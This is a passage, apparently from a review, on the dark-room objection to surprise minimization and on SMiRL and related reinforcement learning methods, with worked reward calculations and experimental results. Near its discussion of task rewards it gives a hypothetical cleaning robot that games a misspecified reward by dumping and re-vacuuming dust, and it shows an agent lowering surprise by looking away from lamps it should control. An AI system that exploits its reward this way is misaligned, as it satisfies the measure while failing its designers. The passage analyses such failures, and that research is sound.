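A small calculation supports them. Suppose the food is farther away, so that the agent needs four moves, with a surprise of 6 bits each, to reach it. Each move after that has a surprise of 1 bit, and each move spent in the dark still has a surprise of 3 bits. An agent that plans nine moves ahead expects a total of 29 bits if it leaves and 27 if it stays, so it stays. With a horizon of eleven moves, the totals are 31 and 33, so it leaves. The two agents have the same preferences and knowledge. An observer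 can tell from whether an agent leaves or stays whether its horizon is longer or shorter than ten moves.

A longer planning horizon does not always favor leaving the dark room. The robot with the running tally moved into the room only because it planned far enough ahead. Whether planning further ahead favors leaving depends on what there is to learn outside and on the agent's preferences.

In a simulation, the horizon is a definite number. Nuijten and colleagues used four moves for the T-maze, three for the harder maze and twenty for the key and the door, and Mirza and colleagues used a single eye movement. Such models make predictions that could fail, but the researchers chose these numbers to suit each task rather than deriving them from the free energy principle. To apply the reply to people in dark rooms, someone would have to measure how far ahead a person plans in one setting and use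 the same figure in another.

### Poems, rollercoasters and falling error

Even with a fixed horizon, the appeal to information has to account for things people do without learning much. In their original article, Sun and Firestone mention dancing, reading poetry and riding rollercoasters, and note that people sometimes enter unpredictable situations just for the thrill. Seth and colleagues answer that such activities are distinctive but rare, and that their approach may not explain them in detail. They prefer examples such as eye movements. Sun and Firestone reply that this gets the priorities wrong, since art, adventure and personal growth are a large part of what people live for. They quote Clark, who defends predictive processing but calls the human drive for self-actualization "the most genuinely challenging incarnation of the Darkened Room worry".

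A terminally ill patient who takes a long-planned trip will learn a great deal but has little time left to use that knowledge to prevent surprise. This counts against the claim that people explore in order to reduce later surprise, but not against expected free energy, which credits information whether or not the agent can ever use it. Someone who rereads a poem they know by heart is a problem for both, because they have almost nothing left to learn from it. Some good poems do reveal something new at each reading, but that doesn't explain why people also return to nursery rhymes.

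The first ride on a rollercoaster may teach people something about the track and about themselves. By the tenth ride they know every drop, but the fall still startles them. Expected free energy assigns no information value to a jolt that doesn't change the rider's beliefs, so to explain why people ride a tenth time, a theorist would have to add a preference for the sensation of falling.

Another reply, from Van de Cruys (2017) and Clark (2018), is that organisms value a high rate of error reduction. On this view, it feels good when errors fall faster than expected, while a constant low level of error is dull. A dark room has almost no error to reduce. A puzzle, a joke or a new piece of music first creates errors and then lets the person resolve them. This describes boredom and play better than a simple preference for low error does, and it fits the rollercoaster, where alarm repeatedly gives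 way to relief.

However, an agent that values falling error is not minimizing error. Suppose a puzzle raises a person's prediction error from 0 to 8 units, and the person then reduces it by 2 units a minute until it is back to 0. Someone minimizing error would have left the puzzle alone. If rises in error counted as heavily as falls, the puzzle would have no net value, because the error ends where it began. The reply works only if people give more weight to the fall than to the rise, or accept the rise for the sake of the fall. But then they should seek out errors for the pleasure of removing them, and premise 1 of the dark-room argument, that everything an agent does serves to reduce its surprise, no longer describes them.

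A defender could try to save the premise by arguing that animals that enjoy reducing their prediction error end up with better models and less error over a lifetime. This is plausible for a young animal at play, but it is an empirical claim, and experiments with artificial agents give it only mixed support. Some agents rewarded for improving their predictions learned less than agents that explored at random. The argument also doesn't explain the appeal of the well-known poem. A person who can recite every line has few errors left to reduce at the next reading, and may love the poem more because they know what comes next.

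## Rewarding a learning agent for familiar states

SMiRL, short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, trains an agent to keep its surroundings familiar and gives it no other task. Berseth and colleagues first posted the method in 2019 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2021. A state is familiar if the agent has visited it often during the current episode. In this respect the agent resembles the robot with the running tally, but that robot only had to choose between two places, while a SMiRL agent has to learn by trial and error what its actions do.

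### From low entropy to a reward

The aim is to keep the entropy of the agent's state low at every step of an episode. Let dₜ(s) be the probability that the agent is in state s at step t if it follows its policy. The agent doesn't know dₜ, so it can't calculate the entropy at that step, but it can estimate how probable each state is with a density model p_θ, where θ stands for the model's parameters. Average surprise under a model is never lower than entropy, so adding up the steps gives

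Σ H(sₜ) ≤ Σ E[ −ln p_θ(sₜ) ]

where E is the average over the states the agent reaches at step t. A policy that reduces the right side lowers an upper bound on the left. Reinforcement learning maximizes reward, so Berseth and colleagues reverse the sign and give the agent a reward of

r = ln p_θ(s)

for each state it reaches. Its total reward is then minus its total surprise.

The inequality is guaranteed only for a model that stays the same across episodes, but SMiRL fits a new model to each one. If a coin toss at the start of each episode decided whether a lamp stayed on or off throughout, the lamp's entropy at each step would be 0.69, because it would be off in half of all episodes. Its surprise under a model fitted to a single episode would still be low, because the lamp never changes within that episode. If the lamp instead alternated between on and off in the same order in every episode,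 its entropy at each step would be zero. But the density model only counts how often the lamp has been on, so the surprise would stay at about 0.69. SMiRL therefore rewards states that have been common in the current episode. A SMiRL agent with such a model would find a garden whose sights came in a fixed, perfectly predictable order as surprising as one whose sights came in random order.

### One step of the loop

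Each episode begins with a history that contains only the initial state. The agent and the algorithm then repeat four operations:

1. The agent chooses an action, given its current state, the parameters θ and the step number t.
2. The environment moves to a new state, which the agent observes.
3. The algorithm calculates the reward, ln p_θ(new state), from the model as it stood before the new state arrived.
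4. The algorithm adds the new state to the history and refits the density model.

At the end of the episode, a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the recorded states, actions and rewards to improve the policy. For video games, Berseth and colleagues used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the future reward of each action. For simulated robots, they used trust region policy optimization, which limits how far the policy can change in one update.

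The algorithm has to score a state before adding it to the history. Otherwise each state would contribute to its own familiarity, and a state the agent had never seen would already have a frequency of one half on the first step.

In *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos*, Berseth (2020) explains that the agent can increase its reward in two ways. It can go to states that are already familiar, or it can change the density model by visiting states that will become familiar later. The second way makes the behavior more complex, because the best next state may be one that earns little reward at first.

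### A light and a shelter

Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that lives in changing weather. Building a house puts the agent in unfamiliar states for a while, but the finished house makes its surroundings more stable.

A simpler case has only one feature, a light, which is on or off with equal probability outdoors and always off in a shelter. The density model records the share of past steps in which the light was off. Suppose the agent has spent 20 steps outdoors, 10 of them dark. Its first step in the shelter earns a reward of ln 0.5 = −0.69, the same as a step outdoors. After 20 steps in the shelter, 30 of the agent's 40 steps have been dark, and another dark step earns ln 0.75 = −0.29.

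| Steps spent in the shelter | Share of dark steps so far | Reward for another dark step | Average reward for a step outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 5 | 0.60 | −0.51 | −0.71 |
| 20 | 0.75 | −0.29 | −0.84 |
| 80 | 0.90 | −0.11 | −1.20 |

As with the robot that kept a running tally, each step in the dark makes darkness more familiar and therefore more rewarding. It also makes the outdoors less rewarding, because a lit moment becomes more unusual. The shelter and the outdoors are equally rewarding at first, but after 80 steps, going outside would reduce the agent's reward by more than one unit on average. All the numbers would be the same if the shelter were always lit.

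The agent can also have a reason to enter a dark shelter that is unfamiliar at first. Suppose the outdoor light is on 80% of the time, and the agent has seen darkness in 4 of its first 20 steps. The agent would earn ln 0.2 = −1.61 for its first step in the shelter, compared with an average of −0.50 for another step outdoors. If the episode has 20 steps left, the agent would earn a total of about −17 by moving in and −10 by staying out. With 100 steps left, the totals are roughly −38 and −50, so moving in is better.

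### Why the policy sees the model, and why each episode starts afresh

The reward for darkness in the shelter rises from −0.69 to −0.29, although the room stays the same. A policy given only the light level could not distinguish the two situations. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action (the Markov property). SMiRL satisfies this assumption by adding θ and t to the state.

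The agent needs the step number as well as the parameters to know how quickly the model will change. After 2 steps, one of them dark, θ is 0.5, and another dark step raises it to 0.67. After 20 steps, 10 of them dark, θ is also 0.5, but another dark step raises it only to 0.52. The step number also indicates how much of the episode remains, which decided whether the unfamiliar shelter was worth entering.

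With both additions, the rule for updating θ is fixed and the reward no longer depends on information missing from the policy's input. Berseth and colleagues conclude that an algorithm that normally converges on a good policy should do so here too. To process the extra input to the policy network, Hugessen and colleagues, whose agents observe a grid of cells, feed the state into one convolutional network and the density model's parameters into another, then combine the outputs.

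The algorithm keeps the policy from one episode to the next but discards the history and the density model fitted to it. Berseth and colleagues describe each episode as a new lifetime. Over many lifetimes, the policy can learn how states become familiar and which early actions lead to higher rewards later.

A permanent history would make this much harder. After 2,000 outdoor steps, half of them dark, 20 steps in the shelter would raise the share of darkness only from 0.5 to 0.505, so the agent would see almost no benefit from moving in. The history would also include the results of the agent's early mistakes, which would then count as familiar.

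In the Tetris experiments, the board resets when the blocks reach the top, but the episode continues and the history keeps growing. If losing ended the episode, an agent could improve its total reward by losing quickly, because the reward for each step in Tetris is the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive.

### What the density model counts as familiar

SMiRL can use any kind of density model, and most of the experiments use very simple ones. The Tetris board has 4 columns and 10 rows, and the model treats each of the 40 squares as a separate coin toss (a Bernoulli distribution). For square i, θᵢ is the share of past boards in which a block occupied it. The reward is

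r = Σ [ sᵢ ln θᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) ln(1 − θᵢ) ]

where sᵢ is 1 if the square is now full and 0 if it is empty. If a block has occupied a square in 9 of the last 10 boards, a full square contributes −0.11 to the reward and an empty one −2.30. A frequency of exactly 0 or 1 would make the first exception infinitely bad, so a programmer has to keep the frequencies slightly away from those limits.

Because the model treats the squares independently, it cannot represent whole patterns. If the board alternates between a checkerboard and its reverse, every square is full half the time, so the surprise is 40 × 0.69, or about 28, at each step. Random noise would be equally surprising to this model. A model that could represent the two patterns would have a surprise of only 0.69.

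For the robots and a first-person shooting game, the model fits a separate Gaussian to each feature, such as the angle of a joint or the brightness of a pixel. The researchers first shrink the game's images to 10 by 13 pixels. Leaving out a constant, the reward is

r = −Σ [ ln σᵢ + (sᵢ − μᵢ)² / 2σᵢ² ]

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of feature i so far in the episode. This formula gives a large reward for stillness. Each tenfold reduction in σᵢ adds 2.3 to the reward for a feature at its mean, and the reward has no upper limit as σᵢ approaches zero. A programmer therefore has to set a minimum for σᵢ if a feature can stop changing completely.

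Comparing images pixel by pixel is a crude way to judge whether they show similar situations. For some tasks, Berseth and colleagues therefore measure surprise in a compressed representation, using a variational autoencoder, a neural network that turns each observation into a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the observation from the list. SMiRL then fits its Gaussians to those numbers.

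An autoencoder needs far more data than one episode supplies, so the algorithm trains it at the end of each episode on everything the agent has seen so far. The algorithm resets only the Gaussians between episodes. Changes in the autoencoder can therefore give the same state a different reward later in training. The policy's input does not include those changes, so the argument about convergence no longer applies. The researchers nevertheless found that the changing representation did not hurt their results and often improved them.

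### A surprise minimizer without preferences

SMiRL comes close to the agent the dark-room objection describes. Its reward depends only on how unsurprising its states are, so everything it learns to do serves to reduce surprise, as the objection requires. Because the density model learns from the current episode, any state the agent can hold constant eventually becomes familiar. Whether the agent ends up idle then depends on its surroundings and the length of the episode.

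Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) point out in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* that Friston's appeal to built-in expectations does not apply to such an agent, because SMiRL's reward contains none. In their view, the agent escapes the dark room only because its designers limit it to environments that keep changing on their own.

The design is not completely neutral, however. The initial state is the first entry in the history, which gives an agent that starts in a lit room a slight reason to stay in the light. The researchers also choose which features the model includes and how it represents them. But none of these choices directly rewards the agent for finding food, company or a high score. When SMiRL produces useful behavior, the usefulness must come from how the environment responds to the agent.

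### Starting the model from demonstrations

An engineer can give SMiRL preferences without changing the algorithm by adding examples of desired states to the history before the episode begins. The density model then treats those states as familiar from the first step. The examples can come from an expert's demonstration or be single states the engineer wants the agent to reach. They don't need to include the actions that led to those states.

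Berseth and colleagues tested this in Tetris by starting the history with a board they had designed, which showed either a box or a checkerboard. In each case, the agent placed its blocks to imitate the pattern. The checkerboard is the more informative test because the ordinary SMiRL agent learns to clear rows, and the checkerboard's gaps prevent that. The researchers illustrate the result with frames from two episodes, so the test shows that the agent can imitate a pattern but not how reliably it does so.

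These preferences resemble the prior preferences in Friston's account, but experience can weaken them. If the history in the shelter example began with 95 lit states and 5 dark ones, the first dark step would earn a reward of ln 0.05 = −3.0. After 90 dark steps, darkness would be as familiar as light. The initial examples make some states more rewarding at the start, and the agent strengthens that advantage if it reaches them early. An agent that can't reach them will gradually come to favor whatever it experiences instead.

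In a second test, the researchers used recordings of walking to help a simulated two-legged robot learn to walk. The robot received a task reward for moving at close to 1 meter per second, plus a SMiRL reward of similar size. One version started its density model with eight recordings, each 256 steps long. It fell less often during training than a version with the same rewards but no recordings, which fell less often than a version with only the task reward. The recordings helped even though the density model ignores the order of the poses. But because the robot also had a task reward, the experiment doesn't show that the recordings alone would have taught it to walk.

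In *Imitation with Neural Density Models*, Kim, Jindal and colleagues (2020) also reward an agent for reaching states that are probable under a model of an expert's behavior. Their model covers actions as well as states, and it stays fixed while the agent learns, so experience can't weaken the agent's preferences. They also add a reward for entropy, which encourages the agent to spread its time across the full range of the expert's behavior.

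The entropy term has the same effect as the one that drew the garden robot away from the picture of the hedge. Suppose an expert spends 60% of the time in a lit room and 40% in a dark one. Without the entropy term, an imitator would do best to stay in the lit room all the time, but with it, the best policy is to divide its time as the expert does.

SMiRL has no such term, and updating its history has the opposite effect. Each step in the light makes light more familiar, so an agent that began with the expert's 60–40 split would have more and more reason never to enter the dark room. Starting from examples therefore works better for showing an agent a condition to maintain, such as a pattern on a board, than for teaching it the full range of an expert's behavior.

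## Unstable environments, where low surprise takes work

Suppose a robot looks after ten lamps, all of them on, and receives the SMiRL reward for familiar states. In a static environment the lamps stay on, so a robot that does nothing has no surprise, and pressing any switch can only add some. Now suppose a faulty circuit flips one lamp at random at every step. If the robot does nothing, each lamp ends up off about half the time, and the average surprise rises towards 10 × 0.69 = 6.9. If the robot flips back whichever lamp has just changed, it always sees nine lamps on and one off, and its average surprise is only about 3.3. The faulty circuit makes the environment unstable, meaning that its states become more varied unless the agent acts to prevent it.

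The dark-room argument depends on the agent being able to reach a place where its input will stay the same. The room with the faulty circuit has no such place, so the robot has to work to keep its input steady. It would have worked just as hard to keep the lamps off if they had all been off at the start, because it has no preference for light.

In the 2020 essay on SMiRL, Berseth argues that the real world is unstable in this sense. Weather, predators and other people supply plenty of novelty, and living things struggle to keep their bodies and homes in order. Simulated benchmark worlds often lack such forces, which may be why curiosity works so well in them. The contrast is fair, but people also build quite static environments, such as a bedroom with the door shut. An agent that builds a shelter against the weather has a reason to finish it and perhaps to repair it later, but no obvious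 reason to go out again.

### Measuring instability

To compare environments, Berseth and colleagues calculated the entropy of the states that trained agents reach minus the entropy of the states that a randomly acting agent visits. This difference can be called an entropy gap. A negative gap means that random play is disorderly and that control can remove much of the disorder. A positive gap means that random play leaves little disorder to remove, so an agent has to act purposefully to see more variety.

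The gap is −10.4 for Tetris. In the shooting game Doom, it is −8.5 for the TakeCover scenario and −43.4 for DefendTheLine. For Berzerk, an Atari maze game, it is +14.3. The sign is more informative than the size because entropy adds up over the features of a state, and a Doom image has many more features than a Tetris board. A gap of −43.4 therefore doesn't mean DefendTheLine is four times as unstable as Tetris.

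The measure doesn't cleanly separate the chosen environments from ordinary benchmarks. The standard Atari games Assault and Space Invaders also have negative gaps. In RiverRaid, another Atari game, the SMiRL agent ended with more entropy than random play. An ideal entropy minimizer could never do worse than random play, because it could always choose its actions at random. The RiverRaid result therefore reflects either a failure of learning or a poor match between the reward and the entropy it is meant to reduce. Any measure that relies on trained agents has this weakness, since an environment can look stable just because the algorithm never learned to control it.

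### Tetris and Doom without a task reward

In the Tetris experiment, the board has ten rows of four squares, and each piece covers three squares. The agent can place at most ten pieces before it has to clear a row, and to continue indefinitely it must clear three rows for every four pieces. A piece falls at every step and the agent only chooses where it lands, so it cannot do nothing.

Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL with two novelty-seeking methods. The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) rewards an agent for transitions it predicts badly. Random network distillation (RND) rewards it for unfamiliar observations. RND detects these by training one neural network to imitate another and measuring the remaining error. A fourth agent, the "oracle", learned from the game's own reward and showed what was achievable.

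Berseth reports that after 2,000 rounds of training, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly. It never let the blocks reach the top, and it did about as well as the oracle. The ICM agent's game scores fell as training went on because it built more and more distinct patterns of blocks instead of clearing them.

Clearing rows increases the agent's reward because it keeps surprise low. If ten squares near the top have been empty in 99% of the boards so far, a tower that fills them adds about 46 to the agent's surprise, while leaving them empty adds 0.1. A full board also triggers a reset, which changes most of the squares at once. An agent that keeps the pile low avoids both sources of surprise. Visualizations of the density model are consistent with this explanation, since over an episode the model learns to predict blocks mainly in the bottom row.

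Hugessen and colleagues repeated the Tetris experiment in 2024 with five training runs per method. Their surprise minimizer consistently survived beyond 200 steps, which they count as solving the game. They also found surprise a better learning signal than the task reward. In the main text, they describe that reward as being for clearing rows, but in the appendix they describe it as −100 for losing and nothing at any other time, which would give an untrained agent very little to learn from. The replication is useful but not independent, because it used the original Tetris code and Berseth is an author of both papers.

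In TakeCover, enemies appear over time and throw fireballs, and the player can only step left or right. The SMiRL agent learned to dodge, although its reward had no term for damage. An explosion changes the brightness of much of the screen. Suppose one pixel's brightness has averaged 0.3 so far in the episode, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A flash that raises it to 0.8 puts it ten standard deviations above the mean and adds 50 to the agent's surprise from that pixel alone. The novelty-seeking agents had the opposite incentive, and their performance got worse during training.

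The agent presumably learned to avoid flashes rather than injury, though the two occur together in TakeCover. If hits had caused no visible change, SMiRL would have given the agent no reason to dodge them. It would also have given the agent a reason to stay away from harmless fireworks on one side of the room.

### Keeping a humanoid from falling

The same paper tests SMiRL on a simulated humanoid that moves in a vertical plane. In the Cliff task, it starts out sliding towards an edge. In Treadmill, it stands on a small platform that moves backwards at 1 meter per second. In Pedestal, it has to stay on a raised block while random forces push it and objects fly at it. The researchers measured how often it avoided falling.

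On the cliff, the SMiRL agent learned to brace itself against the ground and come to rest at the edge, so it fell much less often. On the treadmill, it jumped forward to stay on the platform longer. On the pedestal, it learned to respond to repeated disturbances and remained on top. The novelty-seeking agents jumped off the cliff and the pedestal and rolled around on the treadmill. Berseth writes that this behavior maximizes "the variety (and quantity) of falls".

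None of these agents received a reward for being upright. On a level floor with no disturbances, a humanoid lying still would have joint angles that never change, and the Gaussian density model would give it a very large reward. Staying upright earns more reward in these tasks because a fall takes the agent over an edge or off a platform, through poses and positions it has not seen before. The agent's surroundings therefore determine whether it learns to balance or to lie down.

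The tasks also differ in how long the agent has to work. On the cliff, its problem is over once it stops sliding, so an environment can be unstable at first and still contain a place where the agent can settle and do nothing. In the pedestal task and Tetris, the pushes and falling pieces keep coming, so the agent needs its skill until the episode ends.

### A safe room in the Haunted House

The Haunted House contains such a place. The environment is a grid of rooms and corridors, and the agent sees only part of it. The agent starts on the left, and enemies pursue it from there. On the far right is a safe room that they cannot enter. To reach it, the agent has to go through several doors whose locations change each episode, so the journey is more surprising than staying near the start.

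A surprise minimizer should still make the journey if enough of the episode remains. Suppose the agent's surprise per step is 5 if it stays near the start and is chased, 8 during the 20-step journey, and 1 in the safe room. Over 100 steps, staying gives a total of 500. Leaving gives 160 for the journey and 80 for the room, a total of 240. The trained agent accepted higher surprise early in the episode and then had much less in the safe room.

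It learned to do so only when the researchers added an exploration bonus, probably because training otherwise discourages exploration that stops short of the room. With the same numbers, an agent that explores for ten steps and turns back has a surprise of 80 instead of 50 and gains nothing. It can learn about the long-term benefit only after reaching the room at least once, and a reward for familiar states doesn't help it get there.

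Seth and colleagues replied that an agent may accept surprise now to have less of it later. The Haunted House supports part of this reply, because once the agent has found the room, minimizing total surprise is enough to make the journey worthwhile. But the reply also needs to explain how the agent discovers what lies outside, and here that discovery depended on a separate bonus. A defender of surprise minimization might point out that evolution could have given animals a similar bonus, but it would then be an additional drive, at least during learning.

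Curiosity can be combined with surprise minimization because ICM's reward depends on transitions, while SMiRL's depends on states. An agent can therefore learn how its actions work while its surroundings stay much the same. When Berseth combined the two on the treadmill, the humanoid did better than with SMiRL alone. If the transitions can be learned, the curiosity bonus shrinks with practice, and the reward for familiar states becomes the main influence on behavior.

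The Haunted House is also the closest the experiments come to an actual dark room. The agent's best plan is to cross the map, enter a room where nothing can disturb it, and stay there. This looks intelligent because the route is difficult and the enemies are dangerous. If the agent had started each episode inside that room, the same reward would have given it no reason to move.

### Whether an orderly game is a well-played game

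Berseth and colleagues say they chose environments that become disordered by themselves. In Tetris, TakeCover and the humanoid tasks, where keeping surprise low takes work, their agents learned to do that work without being told what to do. The experiments therefore cannot show how common such environments are, or whether an agent would do something useful in an environment picked at random.

A second limit is that survival and low entropy coincide here, because losing at Tetris, getting hit and falling over all increase the variety of the agent's states. A high score therefore doesn't show which of the two the agent would favor if they conflicted. The test that began with a checkerboard gives some indication, since the agent copied the pattern instead of clearing rows.

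Hugessen and colleagues then tested MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games not selected for their entropy. In Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, an agent trained on the game's score ended up with about the same entropy as one acting randomly, so a reward that depends only on entropy would differ little between good and bad play. The original Atari version of Space Invaders, however, had a negative entropy gap. The two results don't conflict, because the simplified version has different graphics and rules, but together they suggest that a game can contain plenty of disorder for an agent to remove without its score depending on that.

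The density of moving things also matters. Hugessen and colleagues had their agents catch randomly moving butterflies on a small map of 10 by 10 cells and a large one of 32 by 32. On the small map, even a randomly acting agent ran into most of the butterflies. On the large map it caught few, so the surprise minimizer's learned pursuit made a real difference to the entropy. Both maps have the same kind of randomness, but on the large one an agent can create much more order by deliberate pursuit than by acting at random.

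Furutanpey and Dustdar reran the small version in 2026 with 15 training runs per method. SMiRL caught 2.71 butterflies per episode on average, not much more than the 2.29 of a random walker or the 2.45 of simulated policies that ignored where the butterflies were. RND, a novelty-seeking method, did better, with 3.26, and an agent trained on the task reward caught 4.11. (In a static maze, SMiRL almost never reached the exit.)

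This result suggests that instability does not guarantee that surprise minimization will win, but it is not decisive evidence against SMiRL. Deliberate catching matters least on the small map, and the agents trained for 250,000 steps, compared with 10 million in the experiments of Hugessen and colleagues. RND's success also complicates the claim that novelty seekers merely watch an unstable world change. Hugessen and colleagues had found that an agent with the reverse of the SMiRL reward avoided butterflies, but RND measures novelty differently, and a map with some butterflies gone may count as novel under its measure.

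### Adding surprise to a task reward

Engineers can add SMiRL to an existing task reward. The agent then has a goal besides avoiding surprise, and idleness is less of a danger because it earns no task reward. Berseth and colleagues combined the SMiRL reward with a reward for survival time in DefendTheLine, a game in which the player can shoot advancing enemies, and the combination sped up learning.

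Their walking test is more informative because the two rewards partly conflict. The task reward is for moving, while the other favors joint angles close to their recent averages. A steady gait satisfies both reasonably well because it repeats the same few poses, and a fall lowers both. This may be why the humanoid fell less with both rewards than with the task reward alone. The recordings of walking probably helped further because, without them, the agent had to discover a gait before that gait could become familiar.

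The researchers also suggest, but did not test, that a penalty for surprise could limit the harm from a misspecified task reward, meaning one that fails to capture what its designer wanted. The penalty might discourage accidents, but many exploits are repetitive, and it would do less to prevent those. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for speed might knock over a vase. If it had seen the vase standing all day, the broken pieces would be surprising. But a robot rewarded for each gram of dust could empty its container onto the carpet and vacuum up the same dust again. After a few rounds, this routine would be familiar and incur little penalty. A penalty based on examples of proper cleaning might work better, provided that the robot's own history didn't gradually outweigh them.

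*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applies the combination to an agent that sets energy prices to influence when people use electricity. The agent's total reward is the usual energy reward plus the SMiRL reward multiplied by a weight, α. The reasoning is that large day-to-day changes in people's consumption surprise the agent, so penalizing surprise should encourage it to change their habits gradually, which people might well prefer. The weight matters because an agent rewarded only for stable consumption would have no reason to correct a wasteful habit.

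Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) found no such benefit in *Of Mice and Machines*, which compared reinforcement learning agents with eight mice. The mice crossed an arena of obstacles to reach water while a robot chased them and puffed air at them if it got close. The agents faced a simulated copy of the task, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for a puff. Success rates were similar, at 86% for the mice and about 80% for the agents, but their behavior differed. Mice often kept to the walls, and they waited near the entrance before setting off in about 28% of trials, while the standard agent never waited.

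A hidden predator makes the arena unstable, and waiting to find out where it is looks like a good way to avoid surprise. Han and colleagues therefore added a SMiRL-style penalty to the task reward. The agent took slightly more varied routes but still didn't wait at the entrance. They suspect that the penalty was too indiscriminate, since moving from danger to safety can be as surprising as moving from safety to danger. They had more success penalizing the variance of the agent's value estimates across possible actions, which rose sharply when the predator was near. With this penalty and a training method that gave extra weight to bad experiences, the agent waited in about 32% of trials.

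The experiment is a weaker test of SMiRL than it appears. The researchers measured surprise by a learned model's error in predicting the next state, rather than with a density model of the current episode. Under this measure, staying in a place reduces surprise only insofar as the place is easier to predict, so the mechanism that led SMiRL agents to build up order is missing. The text also describes a penalty for surprise, but the printed formulas add the negative log probability to a reward that the agent maximizes, which would encourage surprise. If the code followed the text, the negative result concerns prediction error in this one task, but if it followed the formulas, the agent was seeking surprise.

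### Robots that make one another predictable

One might expect sensor noise, friction and collisions to make stillness harder for physical robots to achieve. In *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*, Kaiser and Hamann (2024) studied groups of robots that also affect each other's sensor readings. Every robot in a swarm uses the same pair of neural networks, one to choose its actions and one to predict its next sensor readings. An evolutionary algorithm keeps and varies the pairs that predict most accurately. This rewards predictability rather than familiarity, so a regular sequence of changing readings would be as good as a constant one.

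In a simple grid simulation with 100 agents, the swarms formed lines, pairs, clusters and other patterns. Which pattern formed depended heavily on how crowded the grid was. The researchers could also influence the pattern by fixing some of the agents' predictions in advance. When they made the agents expect neighbors directly in front and behind, lines emerged in 90% of 50 runs on a 20-by-20 grid, compared with 25% when all the predictions evolved freely. With every prediction fixed, all runs produced lines. The fixed predictions worked as goals, much like the expectations in Friston's account, and Kaiser and Hamann accept that fixing them indirectly specifies a task.

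More realistic simulations gave less interesting results. Ten wheeled robots shared a small square arena, and evolution ran 20 times for each of five arena sizes. Most swarms either stopped or turned on the spot. Some robots drove toward one another or the arena's edge until a built-in safety rule halted them, which kept their sensor readings constant. Randomly generated networks produced more varied behavior than the evolved ones but predicted much less accurately.

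Kaiser and Hamann had hoped that other robots would encourage activity, since each robot's movements disturb what its neighbors sense. But robots create disorder only while they move unpredictably. All members of a swarm have the same controller, so evolution can remove the disorder, and produce a dark room, by making every robot stop or repeat a simple movement. Kaiser and Hamann conclude that varied behavior needs a carefully configured environment, for example one with dynamic components, and they plan to test their method in surroundings with higher entropy.

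They also had four real robots evolve their controllers in an arena strewn with small wooden cubes that the robots could push. The experiment had five runs of about 65 minutes each, one of which ended early because of connection errors. In one of the other four runs, the robots learned to drive backwards. In the other three, they drove in circles. They had pushed the cubes out of their way early on, and after that their sensors registered almost nothing but the carpet.

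## Surprise about observations, beliefs or the agent's own outputs

The robots that ended up driving in circles on the carpet were rewarded only for predictable sensor readings, and driving in circles made their readings predictable. A robot that can choose what to sense can do this even more easily by looking at something that doesn't change. Suppose the robot that looks after ten lamps sees them through a camera, which it can also point at the ceiling. Its average surprise is about 3.3 if it keeps working the switches, but 0 if it looks at the ceiling, because every image is the same. While it looks at the ceiling, the faulty circuit keeps flipping lamps, and their entropy rises to 6.9, as high as if the robot had done nothing.

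SMiRL's derivation avoids this problem by assuming that the agent observes the whole state. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) drop that assumption in *Information is Power*. They note that Friston and others argued in 2010 that the entropy of an agent's observations limits the entropy of the hidden states. The proof assumes a one-to-one correspondence between states and observations, which fails when any part of the state is out of view. For example, an agent looking at the ceiling sees the same thing under all 1,024 possible patterns of the ten lamps.

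### Beliefs about what is out of view

Rhinehart and colleagues base the reward on the agent's beliefs about hidden states instead of its observations. They illustrate this with a goat that wanders out of view. An agent rewarded for predictable observations can avoid the goat, but an agent rewarded for certainty has a reason to find it and keep watching. If the reward also favors beliefs that stay the same, the agent has a reason to build a fence around the goat.

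Let qₜ be the agent's belief at step t and q̄ the average of its beliefs over the episode. The goal is to keep the entropy of q̄ low. This entropy is the sum of two parts:

H(q̄) = average of H(qₜ) + average of KL(qₜ ‖ q̄)

The first part is the agent's uncertainty at each moment, which it can reduce by looking. The second part is how much its beliefs change over the episode. An agent that knows where the goat is can reduce the second part only by keeping the goat from moving.

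Suppose the goat jumps at random among the four corners of a field. An agent that never looks always gives each corner a probability of ¼, so the first part is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and the second is 0. An agent that always watches is certain where the goat is at every step, but its belief keeps changing, so the first part is 0 and the second is 1.39. If the agent fences the goat into one corner, both parts stay at 0 even when the agent looks elsewhere.

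Rhinehart and colleagues tested several rewards built from these beliefs. "Niche creation" penalizes both parts and amounts to SMiRL applied to beliefs. "Certainty" penalizes only the first. Their main reward, IC2 (intrinsic control via information capture), penalizes only the second. They also tested a reward for information gain. The table gives the reward per step in the goat example, once the average belief has settled.

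| Reward | Never look | Keep watching | Fence the goat in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMiRL on observations | 0 | −1.39 | 0 |
| Certainty | −1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Niche creation | −1.39 | −1.39 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Niche creation plus information gain | −1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| IC2 | 0 | −1.39 | 0 |

Only niche creation makes fencing the single best option. In this idealized case, IC2 gives an agent that never looks the same reward as one that builds a fence, because a belief that is always equally vague never changes. Rhinehart and colleagues chose not to penalize uncertainty in IC2 because they wanted to encourage the agent to explore and perhaps find a broader range of states it can maintain.

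### Training and results

The agent keeps its beliefs in a latent state-space model, a neural network that summarizes the world in 16 variables with 16 possible values each. At every step, the network predicts the next values from the previous ones and the agent's action, then corrects the prediction using the new camera image. Training lowers the network's variational free energy on recorded sequences of images.

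The method uses an exploration policy and a control policy. The exploration policy goes where seven versions of the model disagree, which produces data for improving the model. The control policy learns from the reward being tested. It never trains on the exploration policy's data, but it benefits from the better model.

Rhinehart and colleagues used three kinds of environment in which the agent sees only part of what is happening:

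- In TwoRoom, one room is empty and the other contains moving particles that the agent can freeze permanently. The larger version has 15 by 15 cells and five particles, and the agent sees an area of 5 by 5 cells. Episodes last 100 steps.
- In DefendTheCenter, a Doom scenario, the agent stands in the middle of an arena and can turn or shoot as monsters approach. Episodes last 500 steps.
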